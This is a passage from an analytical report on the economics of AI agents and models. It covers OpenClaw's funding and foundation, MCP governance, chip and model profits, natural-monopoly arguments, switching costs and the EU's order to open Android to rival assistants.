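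Steinberger considered three ways to continue. He could have started a company, and he thought investors would have offered hundreds of millions of dollars, but he feared a conflict of interest. If a volunteer offered to add an audit log, a record of everything the agent had done, the company would be tempted to keep that feature for paying business customers. He could have relied on donations, but he did not expect enough of them. The third option was to join a large AI company. He talked mainly to Meta and OpenAI, and told both that OpenClaw had to stay open source.

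He announced on 15 February that he was joining OpenAI, which already sponsored the project. He explained on his blog, steipete, that he did not want to run a big company again and that OpenAI offered "the fastest way to bring this to everyone". Sam Altman promised that OpenClaw would move to a foundation and that OpenAI would keep supporting it, as Mijares Torres (2026) reported in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*.

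### AI agents as staff

Steinberger's move to OpenAI made far more computing available. He later joked in a talk that he used to be short of tokens and had fixed this "By joining OpenAI". Pike quotes the line in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents*.

The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Steinberger's team of three ran about 100 copies of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on OpenClaw over 30 days. The agents used 603 billion tokens, worth $1,305,089 at list prices, and OpenAI paid for them. They reviewed proposed changes, looked for security faults, removed duplicate reports and wrote fixes. Some also followed meetings and wrote code for features that came up.

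That bill is at least 65 times the monthly loss Steinberger had reported in February, but it is more than OpenClaw needs to spend. OpenAI treated the spending as research into how people develop software when tokens are no constraint. Steinberger said that using the ordinary speed instead of the faster, more expensive mode would have cut the bill to about $300,000. That would still come to $3.6 million a year. OpenClaw needed little conventional capital partly because AI agents did work that employees would otherwise have done, and a company with data centres supplied those agents.

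AI also created much of the work. According to figures from Steinberger in The AI Corner, more than 18,000 people submitted over 111,000 reports and proposed changes in eight months, or about 450 a day. Almost 3,000 of those people got code into the project. Steinberger calls the proposed changes "prompt requests" because so many people send whatever their AI tool produced.

GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* describes contributors who each used automated systems to open hundreds of proposals. Some people copied others' proposals to build a record of accepted work, because the maintainers used such records to judge whom to trust. An attacker could use a false reputation to get harmful code accepted. The maintainers now ask for screenshots, or a transcript of the contributor's conversation with the AI, as evidence that someone has thought about the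 change. They also use AI to review code and often finish promising proposals themselves. A good share of the first-time contributions they accepted came from people who were not developers.

Both predictions about AI and volunteers came true here. People who cannot program contributed useful work, and the volume of contributions overwhelmed human reviewers. The Information reported that the project's volunteers were struggling to keep up with its technical and logistical demands. In OpenClaw's account of its security work, Steinberger wrote that most maintainers had day jobs.

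### Who runs and pays for OpenClaw now

The foundation launched in July 2026 as an American non-profit. OpenClaw's announcement names its first ten full-time employees, six in engineering and four in operations. The University of Michigan is the largest donor. Other major donors include OpenAI, Offline Holdings and the Lobster Computer Company, though the announcement gives no amounts. The announcement is also promotional, and its figure of 4.5 million new OpenClaw agents a week is three times the peak in weekly downloads that Huxiu reported for March.

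Other companies contribute staff and services. Tencent supplies full-time maintainers for security, Red Hat has a dedicated team that includes a core maintainer, and Microsoft and Nvidia contribute engineering work. Vercel, Cloudflare, Convex and GitHub provide infrastructure. Red Hat became a sponsor of the foundation in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

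Steinberger still makes the main decisions, "especially the technical ones". He also works for OpenAI, where he leads Claw Labs, a team that works on improvements the two share. The foundation aims to be neutral toward every model and AI company, and Steinberger says it has sponsors and no owners. But OpenAI pays him, gives money to the foundation, supplies the tokens and sells a competing agent, Dots.

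This is a reason for suspicion, but there is little sign of harm so far. OpenClaw still works with Claude and with open-weight models. Its licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, so OpenAI could not take away what already exists. A better test will come if the maintainers have to choose between what users want, such as a default that sends people to a rival's cheaper model, and what suits OpenAI.

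Version 2.0 of Steinberger's OpenClaw added auditing, role-based permissions and shared workspaces for teams, according to *OpenClaw 2.0 is here, ushering in the era of 'multiplayer' AI coding* (Franzen, 2026). These features are a small piece of evidence about running the project through a foundation, because a company that sold a business edition might have charged for all of them. The release may also reflect what donors and partners want. Franzen sees a personal agent turning into a product for teams and enterprises, a market where Red Hat and Microsoft have customers.

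### The foundation behind MCP

A shared standard takes even less capital to build than a harness, but rivals have to agree on it. Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up on 9 December 2025. The new foundation also looks after OpenAI's AGENTS.md and goose, a harness from the payments company Block.

*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) reports that the foundation had 146 members by late February 2026, 97 of them newly admitted. They include JPMorgan Chase, American Express, Huawei and Lenovo. David Nalley, who works for Amazon's cloud business, chairs the governing board.

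Members pay to join at a silver, gold or platinum tier. If fees averaged $50,000 a year, 146 members would bring in $7.3 million a year, less than the final run of Apertus would cost at $2 an hour. Most of what members contribute is probably their engineers' time.

The membership tiers affect who makes decisions. The eight founding platinum members (Amazon, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) each appoint one person to the technical committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. A Shopify executive represents all the gold members on the governing board. Anyone may watch the technical committee meet, but people who only use assistants have no seat on it.

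Most of these eight companies sell AI models, agents or cloud computing, so they could in principle shape the standards to suit themselves. Their rivalry limits this, since Google has no reason to accept a rule that helps only OpenAI. The arrangement has also helped people who combine tools. In January OpenAI and Anthropic jointly launched MCP Apps, an extension that lets a connected service show forms and charts inside a conversation, and a developer can write one app that works in ChatGPT, Claude, goose and Microsoft's code editor.

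Rivalry protects outsiders less when all the large members want the same thing. They might all prefer an identity check that is easy for a company with a compliance department and hard for someone running a home-made connector. MCP's maintainers are already working on how to establish trust between connectors and assistants that have no prior relationship, and one idea is a registry of approved parts. Such a registry could make tools safer, but it could also give its keeper the power of a systems integrator, as Prencipe describes it.

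### Whether volunteer projects become oligarchies

Foundations and volunteer projects can concentrate power even when no company is involved. In 1911 the sociologist Robert Michels argued, mainly from the history of socialist parties, that even democratic organisations end up controlled by a few leaders who protect their own position. He called this the iron law of oligarchy.

Aaron Shaw and Benjamin Mako Hill tested whether the iron law of oligarchy, the claim that organisations come to be ruled by a few, holds for the kind of peer production that Benkler admired. In *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (2014), they analysed the histories of 683 wikis, websites that volunteers write together, all hosted by the company Wikia. Administrators on these sites can delete pages and block other users. As wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators. Existing administrators did more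 of the editing on pages about a wiki's own rules and organisation, and they undid more of the contributions of experienced members.

Michels would have predicted all three changes. The study is observational, so it cannot prove that growth alone caused them, and it does not show whether they made the articles worse for readers. A large wiki also attracts more disputes, which somebody has to settle. But 683 cases are much better evidence than a few famous successes such as Linux, and they count against the hope that a project will stay democratic merely because volunteers do the work.

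Steinberger has held power over OpenClaw from the start, so it did not drift to a small group. He still makes the decisions, although thousands of people have contributed code. The Agentic AI Foundation's membership rules openly give platinum members their position. People who dislike how either body is run can take a copy of the code and start a rival, which dissatisfied users of GPT-6 Astra cannot do. Starting a rival at this layer takes few resources, and OpenClaw users who moved to Hermes Agent did not need anyone's consent.

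### What the cheap layers borrow

| Layer | Cost | Builders | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Up to $740 billion planned for 2026 by four companies | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | Profits from other businesses, and lately borrowing or reserves |
| Leading closed model | About $490 million to train Grok 4, with earlier research on top | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Investors, customers and parent companies |
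| Open model | About $3–62 million for the final runs compared above, with earlier research on top | DeepSeek, Meta, OpenAI, Ai2, Swiss universities | Company funds, taxpayers, donors |
| Harness (OpenClaw) | A loss of $10,000–20,000 a month at first; later ten staff and $0.3–1.3 million a month in tokens | Steinberger, volunteers, partner companies, a foundation | Steinberger, then OpenAI, the University of Michigan and other donors |
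| Connector standard (MCP) | Membership fees and engineers' time | Anthropic, then 146 member organisations | The members |
| One skill or connector | From a few hours of work | Users and service providers | Mostly their own time |

If OpenClaw's ten employees cost $250,000 each, the staff and the agents running at ordinary speed would together cost about $6 million a year. The one-time cost of training Grok 4 was roughly 80 times that. The estimate leaves out volunteers and the staff of partner companies, but a mid-sized charity could afford even several times $6 million. Connectors and skills cost even less to build. By March 2026, people had published more than 13,700 skills on OpenClaw's sharing site, according to UN University Campus Computing Centre.

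Base models therefore do require capital, but what is built on top of them requires little. Organisation is harder to do without. OpenClaw ran for about eight months on one developer, volunteers and a corporate sponsor before it had permanent staff, and by then its maintainers could no longer keep up. It has needed an institution to handle security, releases and reviewing, the tasks that fit Benkler's conditions least.

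But the low price of a harness depends on somebody else having paid for the model. Without a capable model, OpenClaw only passes messages around. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a researcher at IBM, concluded from OpenClaw that useful agents are "not limited to large enterprises" and can come from a community, according to IBM's *OpenClaw, Moltbook and the future of AI agents*. This is true of the harness, but the model inside it usually comes from a large enterprise, and so did most of the AI that helped to write the harness.

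People who build on a borrowed model can lose access to it, as one of Steinberger's friends did. Steinberger set up OpenClaw for the friend, who is not a programmer, with a Claude subscription of about $100 a month. Within days the friend had built small tools and moved to the $200 plan. Then Anthropic blocked his account because its rules did not allow subscriptions to be used that way. He signed up with the Chinese company MiniMax for $10 a month and carried on.

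## Which layer keeps the profit when parts can be swapped

When Steinberger's friend moved to MiniMax, Anthropic lost a customer. But both companies run their models on expensive chips, so a chipmaker could earn money from his use before and after the switch. Advocates of user-composed tools reasonably expect replaceable parts to weaken the companies that supply them, but a supplier in another layer may gain what those companies lose.

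Suppose an assistant is worth $30 a month to a user, who pays $10 for the harness and $20 for the model. Then an equally good free harness appears. If only one company has a suitable model, it can raise its price to $30, and the user saves nothing. If several companies have suitable models, competition keeps the price at $20, and the user saves $10. But if they all need chips from the same maker, the chipmaker can charge them the equivalent of $10 more per user, which they will pass on to their users.

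### Christensen's claim and the PC

Christensen and Raynor argue in *The Innovator's Solution* that when standard parts make one layer of a product interchangeable, its suppliers have to compete on price and their profits shrink. The chance to earn high profits then usually moves to a neighbouring layer, where performance still falls short and a firm's own design still makes a difference. They call this the law of conservation of attractive profits.

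The usual example is the personal computer. IBM launched its PC in 1981 with a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft, but left Microsoft free to sell that system to others. Compaq and many other companies soon built machines that ran the same programs. Buyers could choose a Compaq over an IBM, so PC makers had to cut prices, and most earned thin margins. Nearly all these machines still needed Microsoft's system and a processor of Intel's design, so those two companies made the large profits. IBM sold its PC business to Lenovo in 2005.

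The claim explains this history better than it could have predicted it. PCs also needed memory chips, but memory makers competed so fiercely that even Intel left that business in 1985. An investor in 1981 who knew only that profit would move to a neighbouring layer could not have told whether to back memory or software. Microsoft's strength also came from the thousands of programs that ran only on its system, a different source of scarcity from the poor performance Christensen had in mind. Despite the law's name, total profit can fall, because buyers keep the money if every layer becomes competitive.

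### Chips and models in 2026

Chips are the obvious scarce layer in AI today. Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent, so products it sold for $100 cost it about $25 to supply. After research and other running costs, it kept about $67 of every $100 in revenue as operating profit.

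Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of about $17 billion between July and September, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the change to computing power rented for short periods. Revenue grew by more than $5 billion between the two quarters, but this rented capacity cost nearly as much. A model company that needs computing power quickly can evidently lose most of its added revenue to the companies that supply it.

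Long contracts may extend this dependence. Anthropic's amended filing for its stock market listing puts its computing commitments at $895.4 billion, up from $630 billion in an earlier version. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that about 70 per cent of the earlier figure was non-cancellable, so Anthropic has to pay that part even if its customers leave.

However, the loss doesn't mean that selling access to a model is unprofitable. In the second quarter, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing, or about $2.08 of revenue for each dollar of computing. A company can make money on every answer and still report a loss while it pays for the next model. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the leading companies' losses come mostly from investment in research and growth. It also cites a report in The Information that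 OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion by early March.

Customers do move between model companies. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter on several unpopular versions of Opus and on the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Revenue still rose by about 46 per cent that quarter.

Nvidia's position is not guaranteed either. Google designs its own AI chips, and AMD and Intel want more of the market. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall to 71–72 per cent next quarter and has an agreement to buy Hugging Face, where most prominent open-weight models are published, according to a summary of its filing, secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Nvidia has good reason to want free models, because the less people pay for a model, the more they can spend on the chips to run it. If the purchase goes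 through, the company that profits most from chips will also own the main place to find models that can replace closed ones.

The price of a given level of ability has dropped quickly. Goldstein and Salib compare OpenAI's o3, which cost $10 per million input tokens, with its more capable successor GPT-5, which cost $1.25 in August 2025. A user's bill may not fall eightfold, because agents use far more tokens than chatbots and an inefficient harness can cancel much of the saving.

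### Cheap models that customers passed over

If models were fully interchangeable, customers would choose the cheapest one that was good enough. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, tested this with data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers reach hundreds of models through one connection. They matched use and prices from May to September 2025 with the models' scores on standard tests. They estimate that OpenRouter handled just under 1 per cent of the market for model access.

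| Measure, summer 2025 | Open models | Closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | About 20% | About 80% |
| Share of revenue | About 4% | About 96% |
| Average price per million tokens | $0.23 | $1.86 |
| Score on graduate-level science questions | About 90% of the closed models' score | 100% |

Open models are cheap mainly because anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to them. Sixteen companies offered DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. The best open models also caught up faster on the science questions, taking an average of 13 weeks to match the best closed model in the first half of 2025, down from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024.

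Open models were used 63 to 88 per cent less than closed models with similar prices and scores. For example, Alibaba's Qwen 235B scored higher than GPT-4.1 on science and coding and cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with GPT-4.1's $2, but GPT-4.1 had far more users.

Nagle and Yue then calculated what would happen if every customer of a closed model switched whenever an open one was both cheaper and better on the tests. OpenRouter's customers would have saved about 70 per cent of their spending. The same rate of saving across a market of $35.1 billion would be $24.8 billion for 2025. Other estimates of market size and other ways of choosing the substitute give savings between $20.1 billion and $48.3 billion.

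This figure is better understood as what customers pay for reasons the tests don't measure than as money wasted. Customers may value reliability or a familiar supplier, may distrust Chinese companies, or may have spent weeks adapting their instructions to one model. Nagle and Yue could not separate these reasons. The calculation also leaves out chatbot subscriptions and models that people run on their own machines, and it assumes that customers elsewhere behave like OpenRouter's. Customers could get some of the saving without open models, because the companies that sell closed models offer cheaper versions too.

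Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) uses the same figures as evidence that closed suppliers lock in developers, but the figures don't establish that. Lock-in is also a weaker explanation on OpenRouter than elsewhere, because the service exists to make switching easy. The data do show that a replaceable model can keep most of the revenue for a while, even when customers are unusually free to leave.

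The investor Tunguz reports in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that open models accounted for 69.1 per cent of tokens on OpenRouter by mid-2026. That is more than three times their share a year earlier, and is evidence against any theory that customers are stuck with closed models. Open models' share of revenue will have grown less. In Nagle and Yue's data, they cost about 16 per cent as much as closed ones. If that ratio still held, open models would earn only about 26 per cent of the revenue (0.691 × 0.16 ÷ (0.691 × 0.16 + 0.309)).

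Developers who use OpenRouter are also not typical of the public. Someone who uses Muse or Tasks in Gemini never sees a list of models with prices.

### Is AI a natural monopoly?

The case for lasting concentration begins with costs. An industry is a natural monopoly if one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several could. If training a model costs $1 billion and serving each user costs $10 a year, one firm can train a model and serve 100 million users for a year for $2 billion. Two firms with 50 million users each would spend $3 billion in total, because both have to train a model.

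Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly for similar reasons, though they expected stronger competition among models behind the leaders. Brookings adds that the leading companies control resources their rivals need. Three firms provide about two-thirds of the world's cloud computing, and each also wants to lead in AI.

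Goldstein and Salib accept that training a model is expensive and running it is comparatively cheap. But nearly all software is expensive to develop and comparatively cheap to run, and most software markets have more than one supplier. They argue that whether rivals can enter depends on the cost of training relative to the size of the market. In their example, a company spends $1 billion on training and $5 billion a year on running the model, and brings in more than $10 billion, which is enough for rivals to afford to enter.

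The comparison is right, but the $1 billion figure is too low because it leaves out research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. OpenAI expected revenue of about $13 billion in 2025. Subtracting $5 billion for running the models leaves $8 billion, which would cover eight $1 billion training runs but only one $5 billion research programme. Revenue has grown greatly since then, but so have the companies' commitments, so this arithmetic can't show how many leading firms the market can support.

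Their stronger argument is that a company can follow the leaders cheaply. Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. That alone doesn't make following six months behind cheap, because the computing needed has by then fallen only to 2^(−6/8), or about 59 per cent, of its original level. It takes more than two years to fall to a tenth.

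Goldstein and Salib also point out that performance improves slowly as computing grows. If a model's errors in predicting text are inversely proportional to computing raised to the power of 0.05, close to what early research at OpenAI found, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing has errors about 12 per cent larger (10^0.05 ≈ 1.12). That gap matters more for some tasks than others, since small errors add up over a long job.

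Followers can also save money by learning from the leaders' models, for instance by training on their answers, a method called distillation. If open models depend on this, they are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp", as Artzi writes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*. Such dependence would also complicate Nagle and Yue's $24.8 billion, because if every customer switched, there might be less money to train the models that open developers learn from.

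Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* suggests that copying may not stay so easy. Developers of leading models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in a simulated environment and receives a reward when it succeeds. A rival can collect a model's answers but can't easily see those environments. The article also suggests that public tests may miss many of the latest improvements, which would make open models look closer to the leading models than they are.

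Goldstein and Salib also argue that, because of reinforcement learning, well-designed practice problems now matter far more than user data, so a company with fewer users can still build a leading model. Critics had feared that popular products would collect more data from users, improve, and attract still more users. Goldstein and Salib add that customers like different models for different jobs, which leaves room for several suppliers even if one model is best on average.

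The evidence so far fits a small group of leaders better than a single monopolist. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have each had a claim to the best model in recent years. Another Interconnects piece predicts an oligopoly similar to today's cloud market, alongside a larger open-model economy whose revenue is spread over many companies. The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since both expect few companies at the front and more competition behind them.

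Followers can hold prices down only if they keep releasing models. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate why companies give models away. They found that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the cost, so the companies must be counting on later gains. A company that stopped expecting those gains would have little reason to keep giving models away.

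Goldstein and Salib would leave the industry alone for now, even if it turned out to be a natural monopoly. They argue that temporary high profits encourage companies to build better models and that followers soon compete those profits away. They are also sceptical of a publicly funded competitor because private investment in AI is already so large. This is a fair objection to a public model meant only to lower prices, but it does not address the case made by Schneier and Sanders, who want public models because they would serve different aims.

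### Flat plans and always-on agents

A supplier can limit the tools its customers build without refusing to sell to them. It can charge them more than it effectively charges itself, change its terms, or add a tool's best feature to its own product.

Google did the first two in February 2026. Some OpenClaw users had signed in through Antigravity, Google's coding environment, which let them use Gemini under their flat monthly subscriptions. Google began restricting their accounts in the middle of the month. According to *The Agent War Gets Real*, a newsletter article, one subscriber who paid $250 a month lost access on 12 February without warning or a refund, and Google's terms had not clearly forbidden this use. Some people thought they had lost their entire Google accounts, though Google had blocked only Antigravity.

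On 27 February Google restored the accounts but kept the rule. Its updated guidance required an API key for OpenClaw, Claude Code and OpenCode, with usage charged by the token. Anthropic's April ban on using Claude subscriptions in OpenClaw had the same effect.

Such rules have an economic reason. Suppose 100 people each pay $20 a month. Ninety of them cost the company $5 each, and ten heavy users cost $100 each, so the company takes in $2,000 and spends $1,450. If agents that run all day turn twenty of the other 90 into heavy users, the company spends $3,350 and loses money on the plan.

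But the company can fix this by raising the price, capping everyone's use or excluding outside agents, and only the last favours its own software. By May, Google was offering a round-the-clock agent through the Gemini app, so it had no objection to continuous use as such. Google can control how many tokens its own harness uses, but not how many OpenClaw uses. It could still have given subscribers a fixed allowance to use in any harness.

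The analyst who paid $25 to $50 a day to use OpenClaw with Claude after April would have spent $750 to $1,500 a month, compared with $100 or $200 for one of the bigger Claude subscriptions. Even if the subscription covered only half as much work, a rival harness would have to be far better to justify the extra cost. A neutrality rule like the one Ramzanali and Wheeler propose would need a way to compare a flat price with a metered one.

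OpenAI, by contrast, lets some subscribers use their ChatGPT allowance in partners' apps. This shows that flat-rate plans and outside tools can coexist, although OpenAI chooses the partners.

Model companies also have reasons not to put too much pressure on developers. Most of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue came from metered token use and a smaller part from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). If outside tools disappeared, Anthropic could lose some of its best customers. OpenClaw users can also switch models, so the limits hurt most when only one model is good enough for the job.

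Suppliers can have a similar effect without changing prices if they change how outside programs connect to their models. Brookings notes that hundreds of applications faced costly migrations when OpenAI did this with GPT-3.5. Suppliers can also compete with outside tools directly. On 20 March, Anthropic released Claude Code Channels, which lets people send Claude Code instructions through Telegram and Discord, much as OpenClaw does. Copying a good idea is ordinary competition, and users benefit from it. But a supplier that can see which outside tools become popular, set their costs and then release its own version has advantages that an independent rival lacks.

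### Profit and benefit to users

A concentrated layer can take most of the profit and still leave people much better off. Consumer surplus is the difference between what a product is worth to someone and what they pay for it. Nagle and Yue cite a survey-based estimate by Collis and Brynjolfsson of $97 billion in consumer surplus from chatbots such as ChatGPT, more than seven times the revenue OpenAI expected for 2025. Survey respondents may misjudge what a chatbot is worth to them, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that users have kept much of the value so far.

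A monopolist that sets its price to maximize profit can still leave customers with some of the gains from a better product. Suppose an assistant costs nothing to supply, and 100 potential customers value it at amounts spread evenly between zero and $100 a month. The monopolist earns the most by charging $50. Fifty people buy, the company earns $2,500 a month, and its customers get value worth $1,250 more than they pay. If the assistant becomes twice as valuable to everyone, the most profitable price rises to $100 and the customers' gain doubles to $2,500.

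Competition would do much more for them. If it drove the price of the improved assistant down to its cost, all 100 people would use it, and together they would gain $10,000. So a falling price or a better product doesn't show that nobody has market power. PC buyers got better and cheaper machines for decades while Microsoft and Intel earned large profits.

A company with low profits can still have a lot of power. Goldstein and Salib describe a possible 2045 in which four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year but compete so hard that they keep only 1 per cent of it as profit. Each would earn $100 billion, while most of the value would go to the rest of the economy, unless a chipmaker or another supplier captured it first. They acknowledge that such companies would still be immensely powerful. For example, a company with a 1 per cent margin could decide what its assistant recommends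 to a billion people.

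## Whether users can leave, and whether outside tools can get in

A company can steer the purchases of a billion people only while they keep using its assistant. Leaving is easy if people can take their context with them or rebuild it quickly, and if the new assistant can reach the same mailbox, shops and phone functions as the old one. The company they are leaving largely controls whether they can take their context. Other companies control the mailbox, the shops and the phone. Since June 2026, regulators and judges have overruled three of the largest of these companies.

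### What leaving costs

Suppose someone would need 20 hours to teach a new assistant the preferences, contacts, standing instructions and state of unfinished work that their current one already holds. If they value their time at $30 an hour, switching costs them $600. The current supplier can therefore charge up to $600 more than an equally good rival before this user leaves, which is $25 a month over two years.

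If the user can move 30 per cent of the context to the rival, only 14 hours of work remain. The switching cost falls to $420, and the highest extra charge to $17.50 a month. In general, that monthly charge is

h × w × (1 − s) / m,

where h is the hours needed to rebuild everything, w is the value of an hour, s is the share of those hours that portability saves, and m is the number of months over which the user spreads the cost.

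The share s can differ greatly from the share of data that moves. A user might export ten thousand documents in a minute, then spend weeks correcting a new assistant because they never wrote down which clients expect a formal tone.

Competition between suppliers may reduce this gain. A company that expects to collect an extra $600 from each user later has a reason to attract new users now with free months or a cheap device. If several companies do this, a new user may receive most of the $600 up front. The economist Paul Klemperer described this pattern of early bargains and later high prices in a 1995 survey, though he concluded that switching costs usually raise prices overall.

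Early discounts also favour companies with a lot of money. Attracting a million users at $600 each takes $600 million upfront, which Meta could afford and a small harness maker could not. A supplier can also keep its price the same and still exploit users who are reluctant to leave, for example by showing more adverts or slanting its recommendations. New users can compare prices but can hardly predict how a supplier will treat them in two years.

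The cost of leaving grows as context builds up. If each month of use adds one hour of rebuilding, the earlier figures describe a user after 20 months:

| Months of use | Cost of leaving | Highest extra charge per month over two years | The same if 30% of the context moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $180 | $7.50 | $5.25 |
| 20 | $600 | $25.00 | $17.50 |
| 36 | $1,080 | $45.00 | $31.50 |

The real increase probably slows down, since last year's projects stop mattering. Better AI could also shorten the rebuilding, because a new assistant with access to the user's mailbox could work out many preferences from five years of email in minutes. An OpenClaw user can switch more easily than most, because another program can read a copy of the memory files.

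In *Protocols and Power*, Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025) expected AI companies to rely more on context as their models became interchangeable. They describe a "context flywheel", in which data from conversations and uploaded files improves a product and so attracts more users. In 2025, ChatGPT's memory stored details such as whether a user had a child or an ADHD diagnosis. OpenAI gave outside developers no way to read those memories, even with the user's consent.

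The flywheel combines two effects. A large user base is supposed to make the product better for everyone, and the assistant also learns about each person who uses it. The second effect is better established, since Goldstein and Salib's doubts about the value of user data apply to the first. The $600 in the example depends only on what the assistant has learned about one person, so it would exist even if nobody else used the product.

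### The Interoperable Context letter

In December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, promised to make some context easier to move. Their open letter, Interoperable Context (2026), commits them to "expanding support for standards that enable interoperable context" by adopting and extending existing standards and developing the missing ones together. It names MCP, AGENTS.md, Agent Skills and Agent Plugins as the foundations.

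In the letter's examples, a support team could run several agents from one knowledge base, an engineering team could adopt a coding agent that can already work with the team's code, and an individual could try a new agent without rewriting instructions and skills.

The signatories also set a limit, writing that users and platforms may reasonably expect conversation histories, memories and personalisation to be "kept private within an agent or host platform". These are the hardest parts of an assistant's context to replace, whereas many people already have their documents and written instructions as files. If such files account for 30 per cent of the rebuilding time in the example, the four companies could keep every promise in the letter and still leave a switching cost worth $17.50 a month.

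Privacy is a good reason to be cautious about exports. A conversation history may contain other people's secrets, and a thief who gets into an account could export it. But a company could protect users from strangers and still let them take their own memories elsewhere. The letter does not forbid this, though its wording gives a platform's expectations the same standing as a user's.

The letter has no deadlines, tests or penalties, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and Apple had not signed it when it appeared. The signatories probably expect to gain from what they promised. Notion stores documents that many agents could use, and OpenAI benefits if people can bring their instructions over from Claude or Gemini.

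Moure and colleagues had asked for much more. They wanted users to be able to move memory between assistants too, through MCP, which would let one assistant answer requests from another. A user could choose a separate memory service that every assistant reads and updates, or each assistant could make its own memory available to the others. Separate memory services existed in 2025, but no standard specified which facts they should share or how users should consent. If companies refuse to cooperate, Moure and colleagues suggest that regulators consider treating a compulsory built-in memory as illegal tying, which means forcing customers to take one product to get another.

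Existing law covers part of this. According to Moure and colleagues, European data protection law gives people a right to move the data they supplied and the data a company recorded about their activity, but usually not the conclusions the company drew from it. California treats these conclusions as personal information and lets people ask to see them. A person could paste a list of them into a new assistant, though that is not the same as moving a working memory.

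### Walled gardens and an open web of agents

Moving context to a new assistant is not much use if that assistant cannot do anything with it. *The Agentic Economy* (2025), by Rothschild, Mobius and eight colleagues, all at Microsoft Research, describes two ways the market could develop. In its scenario, every consumer has an assistant agent and every business has a service agent. Interactions between these agents are "unscripted" if they can discuss any request in ordinary language, which depends on technology. They are "unrestricted" if any agent may deal with any other, which depends on market power and rules.

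In a walled garden, a company provides the assistant, often for free, and decides which businesses the assistant may deal with, much as Apple and Google decide which apps their stores carry. In March 2025, for example, Meta began offering basic service agents to businesses on Facebook and Instagram, but only users of Meta's platforms could reach them. In an open web of agents, anyone's assistant can approach any business, as any browser can open any website.

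Rothschild and colleagues see advantages in both walled gardens and an open web. The owner of a walled garden can keep out fraudulent sellers, publish ratings and insure users against an agent's mistakes, but it can also take a large share of the profits and limit competition. An open web would spread power more widely, but many companies and governments would have to agree on standards, and agents would need reliable ways to find and trust one another.

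In 2025, some agents, such as Amazon's Rufus and Expedia's Romie, served one company's customers and could not communicate with other agents. More general agents clicked through websites made for people, so they could do only what a site's forms allowed. If a caterer took special requests only by phone, for instance, someone would still have to call.

An open web of agents would make it easier to leave almost every business except the one that supplies the assistant. Rothschild and colleagues describe a woman who stays with her tax preparer because she would have to explain her finances to a new one from the beginning. An assistant that knows her finances could explain them to five preparers at once, which would make it easy for her to change preparers but leave her more dependent on the assistant.

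The choice between a walled garden and an open web is separate from the choice between an integrated assistant and tools that people combine. Muse could deal with every shop on an open web, while OpenClaw, however well its user has assembled it, can't use a shop that blocks it. Open standards don't guarantee competition. Moure and colleagues point out that email and the web run on open protocols, yet Google dominates email and browsers. Rothschild and colleagues expect that, on a web of agents, a dominant service for finding businesses could sell the top places in its rankings, much as search engines sell adverts.

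### Europe's order to open Android

The European Union has gone furthest in using law to open closed platforms to outside assistants. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets duties in advance for very large platforms, known as gatekeepers. One duty is to give competitors' services the same access to a phone's operating system as the gatekeeper's own. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, which enforces the act, specified how this duty applies to AI on Android.

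According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, about 60 per cent of European mobile users have Android devices, and Gemini has had almost exclusive use of functions such as starting an assistant by voice and acting inside other apps. Google must open 11 features to competing AI services free of charge, both on its own Android devices and on those of other manufacturers.

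| Purpose | Feature | What an outside assistant will be able to do | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting it | Long press of the home button | Open when the user presses the button | No |
| | Always-on wake word | Respond to its own name, even with the screen off | No |
| Context | Central access to app data | Search data that apps keep on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
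| | Context-aware intelligence | Suggest actions based on the screen or location | Yes |
| | Ambient data | Use the live microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured integration | Carry out tasks that apps offer, such as sending a message | Yes |
| | Screen automation | Operate an app in the background by imitating the user | Yes |
| | System integration | Change settings such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
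| Resources | Built-in models | Use AI models already on the phone, such as Gemini Nano | No |
| | Own models on the phone | Run other models on the same terms as Google's | No |
| | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

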